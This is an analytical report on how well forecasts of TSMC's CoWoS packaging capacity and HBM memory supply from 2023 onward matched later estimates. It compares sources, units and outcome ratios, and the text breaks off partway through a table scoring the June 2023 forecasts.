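# How accurate forecasts of CoWoS packaging and HBM memory capacity have been since 2023

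## What is being forecast, by whom and in what units

An accelerator is a chip package built for AI computation, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Almost every leading design needs two inputs that have been scarce since 2023. One is CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), the method the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC uses to join processor dies and memory in a single package. The other is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make by stacking memory dies. Their supply limits how many accelerators can be built in a year, so analysts, banks and the manufacturers keep publishing forecasts of both.

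CoWoS packaging and HBM are both still in short supply. In July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still saw little spare packaging capacity (Wang, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, 2026). In October SK Hynix said that the wider memory shortage would last until 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026).

### How an accelerator is put together

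*AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes Nvidia's H100, an accelerator in high demand in 2023, as seven pieces of silicon in one package. The 814-square-millimetre GPU die sits in the middle, with six places for memory around it. In the common 80 GB version, five of these hold 16 GB HBM stacks and the sixth holds a blank piece of silicon that only gives structural support. All seven pieces rest on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon that carries the wiring between them. The interposer rests on a substrate, which connects the package to the circuit board.

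Each HBM stack typically consists of eight or twelve DRAM dies on top of a base die that acts as a controller. Through-silicon vias (TSVs), tiny vertical connections through the silicon, carry power and signals between layers. This design lets a stack exchange 1,024 bits with the processor at once, compared with 64 for an ordinary DDR5 memory module. A circuit board cannot hold so many connections so close together, so HBM is of little use to an accelerator without CoWoS or a very similar packaging technology.

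TrendForce's *Major CSPs Aggressively Constructing AI Servers and Boosting Demand for AI Chips* (2023) divides CoWoS into two stages. TSMC first joins the processor dies and the memory on the interposer ("CoW"), then attaches that assembly to the substrate with solder bumps ("oS"). Making the interposer resembles ordinary wafer fabrication, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion*, and this helps explain why packaging capacity is counted in wafers. TSMC has run the process in volume since 2012 and now offers three variants, described in TSMC's *CoWoS*: CoWoS-S has a silicon interposer, CoWoS-R has one of polymer and copper, and CoWoS-L embeds small silicon bridges and suits the largest packages. Public capacity figures usually combine the three.

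A processor die has to be packaged before it can be sold. In mid-2023 Nvidia was ordering H100 wafers well ahead of need, and Patel and colleagues expected them to sit in TSMC's "die bank", a store of nearly finished wafers, until there was capacity for the later steps. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, denied that AI chips themselves were short: "It is the shortage of our CoWoS capacity," he said, as Shilov reported in *TSMC* (2023). A shortage of HBM also holds up accelerators, because the memory has to be on hand before packaging begins. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that packaging begins roughly eight weeks before the accelerator ships.

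Processor dies are easier to get than CoWoS or HBM, because AI companies can outbid phone and PC makers for the production lines they share. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took about 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025 and about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 10% of its advanced processor wafers. A company that wants more CoWoS or HBM therefore has to wait for new capacity.

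Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory as the main bottleneck after that. The four designers used 98% or 99% of all CoWoS capacity around the start of 2025 and then about 85%, while their share of HBM rose to 97% by the last quarter of 2025. Even a perfect forecast of CoWoS capacity can therefore give the wrong number of accelerators if there is too little memory to fill the packages.

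### Wafers, bits and dollars

Forecasters usually measure CoWoS capacity in 12-inch wafers per month (wpm). They mostly give year-end capacity, the monthly rate a producer can reach in December. When capacity is growing, that rate is well above the year's average, so multiplying it by twelve overstates the year's total capacity.

Multiplying a packager's December capacity by twelve overstates its output for the year if capacity has been growing. For example, a hypothetical packager that ends one year at 10,000 wafers per month (wpm) and then adds 1,000 wpm every month processes 11,000 wafers in January and 22,000 in December, for a total of 198,000. Twelve times the December rate is 264,000, which is a third too high. The gap widens if the new machines arrive late. If capacity stays at 10,000 wpm through June and then climbs by 2,000 wpm a month to the same 22,000, the packager processes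 only 162,000 wafers, and the December rate overstates the total by 63%. Epoch AI instead draws a straight line between year-end figures and adds up the months, which is sensible but assumes a smooth ramp.

Some sources give wafers per year instead. In September 2023, TrendForce's *Facing CoWoS Shortage, TSMC's Taichung Plant Joins Capacity Support* (2023) cited a report that TSMC could package 150,000 to 300,000 "units" a year. If the units are wafers, the average is 12,500 to 25,000 a month. The top of this range is twice the bottom, which makes the figure hard to prove wrong, so a result within the range would be only weak evidence of accuracy.

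The number of accelerators is the number of wafers, times the packages that fit on each wafer, times the share of packages that survive the process (the packaging yield). TSMC says its largest CoWoS-S interposer is about 2,700 square millimetres. A 12-inch wafer has an area of roughly 70,700 square millimetres, so it holds at most 26 of these interposers, and fewer in practice because the wafer is round. Doubling the interposer's area halves that maximum. As accelerators get larger, the same wpm figure represents fewer but more powerful ones.

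Memory forecasts commonly use three units. One is TSV capacity, the number of wafers a month on which a memory maker can form the vertical connections. According to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, tools for this step are the main obstacle to converting ordinary DRAM capacity to HBM, so TSV capacity reflects a real constraint, but it measures equipment rather than output. TrendForce's *HBM3e 12-Hi Faces Yield Learning Curve and Customer Validation Challenges* (2024) reported that Samsung planned to go from 120,000 to 170,000 wafers a month within a year, but warned that the full expansion depended on customers approving the product. Earlier generations had needed at least two quarters for yields to stabilize. Wu (2024), in *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%*, puts the time from wafer start to final packaging at more than two quarters, so TSV capacity added in December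 produces finished memory the following summer.

Bit supply, the amount of memory produced in bits or gigabytes, depends on die size and yield as well as the number of wafers. By Wu's figures, an HBM die is 35–45% larger than a DDR5 die of the same capacity, and its yield is 20–30% lower. If that yield gap is relative rather than in percentage points, a wafer of HBM gives between 48% and 59% as many good bits as a wafer of DDR5. Some bit forecasts count what memory makers produce, while others count what accelerators contain. TrendForce's 290 million GB for 2023, for example, was the memory on that year's AI accelerators. The two totals differ when companies stockpile memory, as Chinese companies did in December 2024 ahead of American export controls.

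Memory makers prefer to give figures in dollars, so Epoch AI measures HBM supply in dollars too. But dollar figures reflect price as well as volume. If makers ship 20% more memory and charge 25% more per gigabyte, the market grows by 50%. In its *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*, TechInsights found HBM selling at nearly the same price as conventional DRAM despite costing about three times as much to make, and expected this to change. A dollar forecast for the coming years is therefore largely a forecast of prices.

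A single announcement can describe the same expansion in several units, with very different figures. Wu expected HBM to occupy about 250,000 wafers a month of TSV capacity by the end of 2024, or 14% of all DRAM capacity. In the same forecast, Wu expected HBM bit supply to grow by around 260% in 2024, to 3.6 times the previous year's level, and HBM's share of DRAM revenue to rise from 8.4% to 20.1%. Comparing a forecast in one of these units with a later figure in another can make an accurate forecast look wrong.

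### Who makes the forecasts

TrendForce is a market research firm that began in the memory market in 2000 as DRAMeXchange. Its research arm sells detailed reports. *HBM Industry Analysis* gives the firm's own estimates of output, TSV capacity, bit consumption, average prices and revenue shares. A few of the headline numbers also appear in free press releases.

TrendForce News shares TrendForce's name and website but is separate from its research arm. It dates from 2023, and each article carries a notice that it "operates independently from our research team". Most of its capacity figures are relayed estimates from unnamed suppliers, a bank or another outlet. A typical article, *Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron Ramp Up HBM Production* (2024), cites the newspaper Commercial Times, which cites industry sources, for a 105% rise in HBM capacity to 540,000 "units" in 2025. The article makes clear only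 in its last paragraph that these units are wafers per month at the end of the year. One sentence in the middle, on which generation of HBM would lead the market, is TrendForce's own view. Attributing the 540,000 forecast to TrendForce would credit the research arm with a newspaper's figure. An exception to this pattern is Chou's *An In-Depth Explanation of Advanced Packaging Technology* (2023), an explainer written for the news site that does not relay other sources.

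SemiAnalysis is a research firm and newsletter led by Dylan Patel. It uses supply chain contacts to build quarterly models of individual companies, and sells most of the results. The free part of *AI Capacity Constraints* includes a figure for Nvidia, a ramp to more than 400,000 H100s per quarter, but only subscribers can see the estimates for each CoWoS customer. Outsiders can therefore score only the forecasts that the firm released for free or that others later quoted, which may not be a fair sample.

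Epoch AI mostly estimates past quantities. Its data on chip components run from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025, and it publishes its method and 90% confidence intervals, which hardly anyone else in this field does. It has no direct view into TSMC's plants and takes its year-end CoWoS figures from TrendForce and SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry website. For the end of 2026, it also uses DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper. Its agreement with TrendForce on CoWoS capacity therefore adds little independent confirmation.

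DIGITIMES relies on sources close to the suppliers and rarely names them. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) relies on "supply chain sources". Two months earlier, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributed the 200K figure to "market chatter". The figure is a monthly rate, which the headline omits.

Investment banks write for clients, and the public usually learns of their estimates from the press. For example, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports estimates from Morgan Stanley. Press reports seldom include the banks' methods. JP Morgan put Broadcom's use of CoWoS in 2025 at 96,000 wafers, while Epoch AI estimated 81,000 for the Google chips that Broadcom helps make. The bank's figure may include chips for other customers, such as Meta, but Epoch AI could not tell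 without knowing the bank's method.

Manufacturers also issue public forecasts about their own business, called guidance. They know more than other forecasters but disclose less. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. Shilov reports that Wei told analysts in 2023, "I will not give you the exact number," and said instead that capacity would double in 2024. Outsiders can check that forecast only by using someone else's estimate of the starting capacity. Customers and shareholders also listen to guidance. A memory maker that predicts a long shortage gives buyers a reason to sign long contracts, though that does not make the prediction false.

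A single claim can pass through several of these sources. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cited TrendForce, which cited supply chain sources and local media. A story repeated by three publications in this way still counts as one claim.

### Scoring a forecast

This report measures error by the outcome ratio, which is the later reported figure divided by the forecast. If an analyst forecasts 50, the ratio is 1.5 if the outcome is 75 and 0.8 if it is 40, so a ratio above 1 means the analyst underestimated supply. It is safer to combine ratios with a geometric mean than with a simple average. For example, a forecast that is too low by a factor of two has a ratio of 2, and one that is too high by the same factor has a ratio of 0.5. Their simple average is 1.25, which wrongly suggests that the forecasts were too low overall, while their geometric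 mean is 1.

The ratio of outcome to forecast is only worth computing if both have the same unit, date and scope. Year-end capacity should be compared with year-end capacity, and bits with bits. Scope can differ because outside packaging and test companies (OSATs) such as ASE and Amkor add CoWoS-like capacity, which some totals include. Suppose a forecast of 50 for TSMC alone was exactly right and the OSATs added 10. Dividing the combined 60 by the forecast would give 1.2, making the forecast look too low even though it was correct.

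TSMC does not disclose its actual CoWoS capacity, so the outcome is also an estimate. Epoch AI uses a range of 65,000 to 75,000 wafers per month (wpm) for the end of 2025, so the ratio of outcome to forecast could be anywhere from 0.93 to 1.07 for a forecast of 70,000. When the ratio is that close to 1, we can't tell whether the forecast was too high or too low.

Each ratio also needs its horizon, the time between the forecast date and the date it is about. In mid-2026, according to Chen, packaging equipment took at least seven to nine months to arrive, so someone who forecasts December's capacity in June is largely counting machines already on order. Someone forecasting eighteen months ahead has to guess what TSMC will decide, because most of the orders have not been placed yet.

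## What was actually built from 2023 to 2026

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so the closest thing to a record is a series of year-end estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch AI estimates capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers per month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Based on the midpoints, capacity grew almost fivefold in two years. The HBM record is more reliable because memory makers disclose some of their sales, but it is in dollars.

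### CoWoS capacity by month and by year

Epoch AI assumes that the monthly rate changes in a straight line between year-ends. On that assumption, the rate rose from 37,500 wpm at the end of 2024 to 70,000 a year later and averaged just under 54,000, for a 2025 total of about 645,000 wafers. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 wafers that year, or 58.5% of the supply, which implies almost the same total.

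The two calculations give different totals for 2024. The line between the midpoints gives about 312,000 wafers, while dividing Nvidia's estimated 187,000 wafers by its 53.4% share of the supply gives 350,000. The outcome ratio for a forecast of TSMC's 2024 total could therefore differ by 12%, depending on which figure the scorer picks.

The total also depends on which months are counted. In a separate analysis of the accelerators produced for 2025, Epoch AI shifts the window back by eight weeks, the time between packaging and shipment, and gets 580,000–625,000 wafers. This total is lower because the shift replaces the last weeks of 2025, when capacity was highest, with the last weeks of 2024.

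These figures cover only TSMC. Outside packagers still had little CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025. That December, TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS-L/ S Reportedly Fully Booked, OSAT Partners Step up* (2025) cited a projection that ASE would more than triple its capacity, to 20,000–25,000 wpm, which implies that ASE had at most about 8,000 wpm at the time. Adding that to TSMC's 70,000 raises the total by about 11%, before counting Amkor.

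### How much of the record is itself a forecast

The range for the end of 2025 may be an old forecast that nobody has replaced with a measurement. Epoch AI credits it to SemiWiki and TrendForce. The SemiWiki source is *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, a forum post by Nenni, a site administrator, with text from the newsletter SEMI VISION. The post lists the same ranges as Epoch AI but marks those for 2025 and 2026 with an "e", for estimate.

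The post is undated, but the file name of one of its images, if read as a computer timestamp, gives 31 December 2024. The text is consistent with that date, since it mentions a permit that one plant received on 3 December and describes the end of 2025 as still to come. On 3 January 2025, SemiMedia's *TSMC to expand monthly CoWoS capacity to 70,000 wafers in 2025* (2025) reported the same ranges for 2025 and 2026 as projections. So the range of 65,000–75,000 now used as the outcome for December 2025 was already circulating as a projection a year earlier.

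The other sources do not clearly resolve the problem. The TrendForce page behind the range may be *TSMC Set to Expand CoWoS Capacity to Record 75,000 Wafers in 2025*, an article of 2 January 2025 that relays a newspaper's projection. If Epoch AI used a later TrendForce page, the range has more support than this suggests. The bottom of the range also matches a DIGITIMES forecast of "over 65,000" by the end of 2025.

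The figures for the earlier year-ends are less doubtful. Nenni listed the 2023 range twelve months after that year ended. The 2024 range dates from the very end of 2024, though TechSpot had reported the same 35,000–40,000 as an expectation in October. A projection made that close to the end of the year is unlikely to be far off.

If the outcome figure is taken from a forecast, that forecast gets a perfect score. A projection of 70,000 wpm made in January 2025 therefore has an outcome ratio of 1 by construction, which is no evidence of skill. Forecasts from 2023 or early 2024 can still be scored, as long as the true figure is near the range. Epoch AI's estimates of each designer's share of capacity are also uncertain, because Epoch AI divides the designer's wafers by a total that depends on the same range.

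At least two estimates date from the end of 2025 or later. The December 2025 TrendForce article cited industry estimates of 75,000–80,000 wpm for "today's" capacity, above nearly all of Epoch AI's range. In August 2026, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026) cited a figure of about 70,000 wpm for 2025, in the middle of Epoch AI's range.

Neither estimate is clearly a fresh count. The higher one matches TrendForce's own forecast of 75,000–80,000 for the end of 2025, which SemiMedia had reported eleven months earlier, in January 2025. The August figure is for "2025", with no month, and is only the starting point for a 2026 projection. The journalists' sources may have confirmed the old forecasts with new information, or they may have repeated the old numbers. A cautious scorer would use 70,000 as the central outcome and also test 65,000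 and 80,000. Using 80,000 instead of 70,000 raises every outcome ratio for 2025 by 14%.

### Checking capacity against other evidence

TSMC has described how fast its CoWoS capacity has grown, but not how large it is. On 11 August 2026, Jun He, its vice president in charge of advanced packaging, told an industry summit that the company had nearly doubled this capacity in each of the past three years. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) relayed the remark from a Taiwanese newspaper.

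If "nearly doubled" means growth by a factor of 1.8 to 2, then 35,000–40,000 wpm at the end of 2024 becomes 63,000–80,000 at the end of 2025. This supports the range for 2025 but is too imprecise to distinguish 70,000 from 80,000. "Nearly doubled" fits 2024 less well, because going from 13,000–16,000 to 35,000–40,000 means growth by a factor of at least 2.2, and about 2.6 between the midpoints. Either the 2023 range is too low, or Jun He was rounding down a faster expansion.

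It is also unclear which three years he meant. In 2023, Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity* cited a DIGITIMES figure of 8,000 wpm for TSMC's capacity then. Three exact doublings of that figure give 64,000 by the summer of 2026, less than TSMC probably had at the end of 2025. Three doublings from the end of 2023 give about 116,000 by the end of 2026, much closer to what analysts now expect. DIGITIMES's *TSMC finally catching up to AI packaging demand*, a second account of the speech, describes TSMC as "roughly doubling" the combined capacity of CoWoS and SoIC, its method for stacking dies directly on one another, over "the past several years". The remark confirms the general pace of expansion but is too imprecise to correct the estimate for any single year.

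TSMC's revenue figures provide a check that does not depend on wafer estimates. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Wendell Huang said that advanced packaging brought in about 8% of revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025. Total revenue grew by 35.9% to $122 billion in 2025, so packaging revenue rose from about $7.2 billion to a little over $12.2 billion, an increase of at least 70%.

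Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent $4.0 billion on CoWoS in 2024 and $8.3 billion in 2025. Subtracting this from TSMC's packaging revenue leaves $3.2 billion and $3.9 billion for other customers and other kinds of packaging. That remainder grew by about a fifth, which is plausible, so the two sets of figures are compatible. This is a rough test, because half a percentage point of TSMC's 2024 revenue is about $450 million, and Epoch AI has to assume prices of $12,000 per wafer for CoWoS-S and $17,000 for the more complex CoWoS-L.

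### Working backwards from accelerators sold

Epoch AI arrives at the designers' use of CoWoS by a separate route, starting from sales:

1. It estimates how many accelerators of each type the designers sold in each quarter, mostly from company revenue.
2. It moves the packaging back by about eight weeks, which puts two-thirds of it in the quarter before the sale.
3. It adds accelerators that went through packaging but had not been sold. These include 600,000–700,000 of Nvidia's H20s, which American export rules stranded in 2025, and about 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock at the end of that year.
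4. It divides the number of accelerators by the packages that fit on a wafer and by the packaging yield.

For example, a million accelerators at 16 to a wafer and a 95% yield would need about 65,800 wafers.

For 2025 the four designers' share of 87% comes to about 560,000 wafers, or an average of 46,700 a month. Capacity must have averaged at least that much. If it started the year at 37,500 wpm and rose in a straight line, it had to reach about 56,000 by December, so the sales data make a year-end figure of 50,000 very unlikely. The data are also consistent with a much higher figure. If capacity reached 80,000 wpm in December, the same 560,000 wafers would be 79% of the year's supply, and the remaining capacity could have served other customers or stood idle.

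In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the four designers accounted for over 90% of both CoWoS and HBM in 2025, and about 12% of advanced logic wafers. The eight-week shift probably explains part of the gap between 87% and "over 90%", since 560,000 wafers is 87% of 645,000 but 93% of 600,000. The conclusion about which inputs were scarce is the same with either figure.

Other analysts' estimates of wafer use are mostly close to Epoch AI's. JP Morgan put Nvidia's use in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, and Epoch AI put it at 187,000. For AMD in 2025, their estimates were 52,000 and 55,000. JP Morgan's 2024 figure for Broadcom was 70,000, compared with Epoch AI's 51,000 for Google, and that gap was smaller in 2025.

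Epoch AI notes that its 2025 shares for AMD and Google agree with SemiWiki's 8% and 13%. Nenni gave the same shares for AMD and Broadcom at the end of 2024, in an outlook for the coming year. If SemiWiki's figures are the ones from that outlook, Epoch AI's reconstruction matches the forecast, but the agreement does not add a second measurement of what happened.

Nvidia's accounts provide a better test of the cost estimates that Epoch AI uses to convert Nvidia's unsold inventory into accelerators, and then into wafers and memory. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 inventory. Because companies record inventory at cost, dividing that amount by Epoch AI's estimate of what an H20 costs to make gives the number of units written off, 600,000–700,000. Other reports gave the same number, which supports Epoch AI's cost estimates.

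### HBM sales

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron do not consistently report HBM revenue on its own, so Epoch AI estimates the size of the market from one supplier at a time:

*HBM market = one supplier's HBM revenue ÷ that supplier's share of the market*

The shares come from Counterpoint Research, a market research firm. Epoch AI estimates SK Hynix's HBM revenue by multiplying the company's total DRAM revenue by the percentage that SK Hynix said came from HBM, which was roughly 30% in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. Micron reported its HBM revenue more directly. It was over $1 billion in the second fiscal quarter of 2025, grew nearly 50% in the third, and was nearly $2 billion in the fourth.

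An error in a supplier's market share changes the estimate of the total market more when the supplier is small. If a supplier with an estimated 20% share sells $2 billion of HBM in a quarter, the estimated market is $10 billion. If its true share is 18%, the market is $11.1 billion, or 11% more. For a supplier with an estimated 60% share and $6 billion of sales, the same two-point error changes the result by only about 3%.

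Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2024 are $2.5 billion, $3.5 billion, $4.9 billion and $7.5 billion, for a total of $18.4 billion. Its quarterly estimates for 2025 are $6.5 billion, $7.9 billion, $9.5 billion and $11.2 billion, for a total of $35.1 billion.

These totals are close to Micron's figures for the whole market, about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. The match is not independent confirmation, because Epoch AI checks its results against Micron's annual figures after picking the most informative supplier for each quarter. Micron also forecasts this market, so scoring those forecasts against its later statements relies on Micron for both the forecast and the result. Goldman Sachs's estimate of $36 billion for 2025 provides some outside support.

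The designers' purchases are another check on the supply estimates. Epoch AI multiplies the memory in each accelerator by a price per gigabyte, allows for packages that fail, and adds memory that Nvidia and AMD had bought but not yet used. This gives HBM purchases of $31.5 billion for the four designers in 2025, about 90% of the market. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates the chance that their estimated purchases exceed the estimated supply for the year at around 5% for HBM and close to zero for CoWoS. Given the number of accelerators sold, the HBM market is therefore unlikely to have been far below $35 billion, unless the assumed prices are too high.

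Single quarters are less reliable than annual totals for scoring forecasts. The drop from $7.5 billion to $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, in the middle of a shortage, can be explained by a rush of shipments to China before American export controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before the controls began. If these were mostly older 16 GB stacks at $12–15 per gigabyte, they were worth $1.3–1.7 billion. Without them, the last quarter of 2024 comes to about $6 billion and the drop disappears.

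That shipment also shows how poorly HBM revenue can track the number of bits shipped. Seven million 16 GB stacks hold 112 million GB, more than a third of the 290 million GB that TrendForce counted on all AI accelerators in 2023, but they were worth less than a tenth of the 2024 market. Newer generations of HBM cost more per gigabyte, so a change in the mix changes revenue even if the number of bits stays the same. Dividing annual revenue by a guessed average price per gigabyte would give only a rough bit total, since a price of $12 gives a total a quarter higher than a price of $15. Revenue is an even worse guide to TSV capacity, because the sales from each wafer also depend on yield.

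### Outcomes for scoring

CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026 is not yet known. Epoch AI uses a range of 90,000–110,000 wpm, which also appears in Nenni's post, but newer projections are higher. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, reported in March that TSMC had raised its target to 125,000. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) relayed a projection of 120,000–140,000 in June, and TrendForce's August article relayed one of 130,000–140,000. These are still forecasts, and using them as outcomes would repeat the problem with 2025.

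The wafer totals below assume a straight-line increase between year-ends.

| Quantity | Outcome | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC CoWoS capacity, end of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 wpm | Fairly firm: Nenni listed it a year later. About 10% either side of the midpoint |
| TSMC CoWoS capacity, end of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 wpm | Fairly firm, though it matches a projection from that October. About 7% either side |
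| TSMC CoWoS capacity, end of 2025 | About 70,000 wpm; 65,000–80,000 is plausible | Weak: the range matches earlier projections. Sales data make a figure below about 56,000 unlikely |
| TSMC CoWoS capacity, end of 2026 | Not yet known | Recent projections run from 120,000 to 140,000 wpm |
| TSMC CoWoS capacity over all of 2024 | 312,000–350,000 wafers | Two calculations from Epoch AI's figures disagree |
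| TSMC CoWoS capacity over all of 2025 | About 645,000 wafers; 600,000–720,000 is plausible | Depends on the weak figure for the end of 2025 |
| CoWoS used by the four designers in 2025 | About 560,000 wafers | Moderate: estimated from sales and inventories |
| HBM market, 2024 | About $18 billion | Fairly firm: Micron's figure, close to the sum of Epoch AI's quarters |
| HBM market, 2025 | About $35 billion | Fairly firm: Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion |
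| HBM market, single quarters | From $2.5 billion in early 2024 to $11.2 billion in late 2025 | Weak: sensitive to market-share estimates and stockpiling |

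## Forecasts of CoWoS capacity for the end of 2023 and 2024

TSMC was processing 8,000 to 9,000 CoWoS wafers a month in early June 2023, according to a DIGITIMES estimate cited in Shilov's *TSMC Adds Advanced Packaging Capacity to Meet Nvidia Demands*. By the end of 2024 it could process 35,000 to 40,000 a month. Forecasts published in June 2023 had put end-of-2024 capacity at 20,000 wafers a month or less, but by March 2024 published estimates had reached 40,000.

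### The forecasts of June 2023

Two of that month's forecasts came from DIGITIMES, and Tom's Hardware reported both. In each, capacity rises from 8,000 wafers per month (wpm) to 11,000 at the end of 2023. Tom's Hardware first reported a forecast of about 20,000 wpm for the end of 2024. Its second article, *TSMC Accelerates Expansion of Advanced Packaging Facilities*, gave 14,500–16,600 and mentioned 20,000 only as an earlier rumour.

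The trade site 3D InCites repeated the lower range in July 2023, but this was the same estimate, not a new forecast. The second Tom's Hardware article says TSMC's Advanced Backend Fab 6 opened "last week", which dates the article to about a week after the plant's opening in June.

TrendForce's research arm projected on 21 June that TSMC's CoWoS capacity would reach 12,000 wafers per month by the end of 2023. It expected "advanced packaging capacity" to then grow by 30–40% in 2024, "given the readiness of related equipment".

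### Scoring TrendForce's forecast

The projection of 12,000 wafers per month (wpm) for the end of 2023 is easy to check because it is specific to TSMC, CoWoS and a date. Reported capacity was 13,000–16,000 wpm, which is 1.08 to 1.33 times that projection and 1.18 to 1.45 times DIGITIMES's forecast of 11,000 wpm. Both forecasts were too low, although they were made only six months ahead.

Reports from the following months support this. TrendForce's *TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Sees Surge with Rush Orders from NVIDIA, AMD, Amazon* (2023), relaying a Taiwanese newspaper, cites industry sources who said TSMC had already reached about 12,000 wpm by late September. That autumn, Zafar's *TSMC Boosts AI Packaging Capacity To 15,000 Wafers Per Month Says Report* put capacity at 15,000 and attributed the increase to modified machines. In early 2024, TrendForce cited the Taiwanese news agency CNA's figure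 of 14,000–15,000 for December 2023. That narrower range gives TrendForce a ratio of 1.17 to 1.25.

For the end of 2024, TrendForce gave a growth rate and no level. Applying the growth rate to its own starting figure gives:

- Low end: 12,000 × 1.3 = 15,600 wpm
- High end: 12,000 × 1.4 = 16,800 wpm
- Lowest outcome ratio: 35,000 ÷ 16,800 = 2.1
- Highest outcome ratio: 40,000 ÷ 15,600 = 2.6
- Ratio of the midpoints: 37,500 ÷ 16,200 = 2.3

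Most of the 2.3-fold miss came from the growth rate. Capacity grew 2.6-fold between the midpoints, but TrendForce's rate implies 1.35-fold growth, which is too low by a factor of 1.9. The remaining factor of 1.2 came from a starting level that was too low (14,500 ÷ 12,000).

That calculation assumes that the growth rate applies to TSMC's CoWoS capacity, which TrendForce did not say. The headline and text use the wider term "advanced packaging capacity", and a note at the end of the release lists Samsung and Amkor processes under advanced packaging. But the growth rate directly follows a passage about strained CoWoS capacity, so many readers will have applied it to CoWoS.

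If CoWoS made up a quarter of the capacity TrendForce had in mind, and the other three-quarters did not grow at all, total growth of 35% would require CoWoS to grow by 140%, from 12,000 to 28,800 wpm. The outcome ratio would then be 1.3 instead of 2.3. This is an extreme case, but it shows that the range of 2.1–2.6 depends on the usual reading of the forecast, which TrendForce did not state explicitly.

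Whether the growth rate refers to year-end capacity or the year's average matters less. If capacity had stayed at 8,000 wpm through June 2023 and then climbed steadily to TrendForce's 12,000, the 2023 average would have been about 9,200. Growth of 30–40% would raise that to 11,900–12,800 in 2024. No source reports TSMC's actual average for 2024, but the yearly totals estimated from Epoch AI's figures imply about 26,000–29,000, or 2.0 to 2.4 times as much.

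DIGITIMES's lower forecast doesn't have this scope problem, because it is explicitly about TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2024. Its ratio is 2.1 to 2.8, and the ratio for DIGITIMES's higher figure of 20,000 is 1.75 to 2.0. So even without TrendForce's growth rate, the June forecasts were too low by a factor of roughly two.

### How the estimates caught up

The first large revision came from JPMorgan. On 16 August 2023, TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Surges at TSMC* (2023) reported the bank's projection that TSMC's capacity would reach 28,000–30,000 wafers per month by the end of 2024, with the expansion speeding up in the second half of that year. This figure excludes the 5,000–6,000 interposer wafers per month that JPMorgan expected the chipmaker UMC to have capacity for.

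The September newspaper report of 12,000 wpm also described a new target. TSMC had been aiming for 15,000–20,000 wpm and had now ordered 30% more equipment, which could raise capacity above 25,000 and perhaps close to 30,000. Suppliers were to install the machines by mid-2024, so the target is probably for that date and cannot be compared with actual capacity in December.

On 13 November, TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS Demand Surges from NVIDIA, Apple, AMD, Broadcom, Marvell* (2023) cited a figure of 35,000 wpm from UDN News, a Taiwanese outlet. UDN described this as about 20% more than TSMC's original target of doubling capacity. If that means growth of 120%, the figure in the headline, capacity started at about 15,900 wpm. If it means 1.2 times a doubled capacity, it started at about 14,600 wpm. Both fit the reported range for the end of 2023.

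The estimates did not rise steadily after that. In January 2024, TMTPost's *TSMC to Further Expand CoWoS Production, Attracting More 'Super Hot Run' Orders* (2024) gave 32,000, a figure that Wccftech's *TSMC to Double CoWoS Production By This Year, Attracting Huge Client Interest* attributed to DIGITIMES. CNA's sources expected 33,000–35,000 by the fourth quarter. In March, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Sensing Increased Orders Again, CoWoS Production Capacity Surges* (2024) relayed a report by the Taiwanese financial news service MoneyDJ that new equipment orders could raise capacity above 40,000.

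TrendForce's research arm published its next figure on 16 April 2024, almost ten months after its first. In *Demand for NVIDIA’s Blackwell Platform Expected to Boost TSMC’s CoWoS Total Capacity*, Kung (2024) estimated that capacity would grow 150% in 2024, to nearly 40,000 wafers per month by the end of the year. This implies a little under 16,000 at the end of 2023, about a third more than the 12,000 TrendForce had projected.

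The table compares each forecast for December 2024 with the reported capacity of 35,000–40,000 wafers per month. The main ratio uses midpoints, and the range in brackets uses endpoints.

| Date | Forecast for end of 2024 (wpm) | Whose figure | Full months ahead | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June 2023 | About 20,000 | DIGITIMES, relayed by Tom's Hardware | 18 | 1.88 (1.75–2.00) |
| Mid-June 2023 | 14,500–16,600 | DIGITIMES, relayed by Tom's Hardware | 18 | 2.41 (2.11–2.76) |
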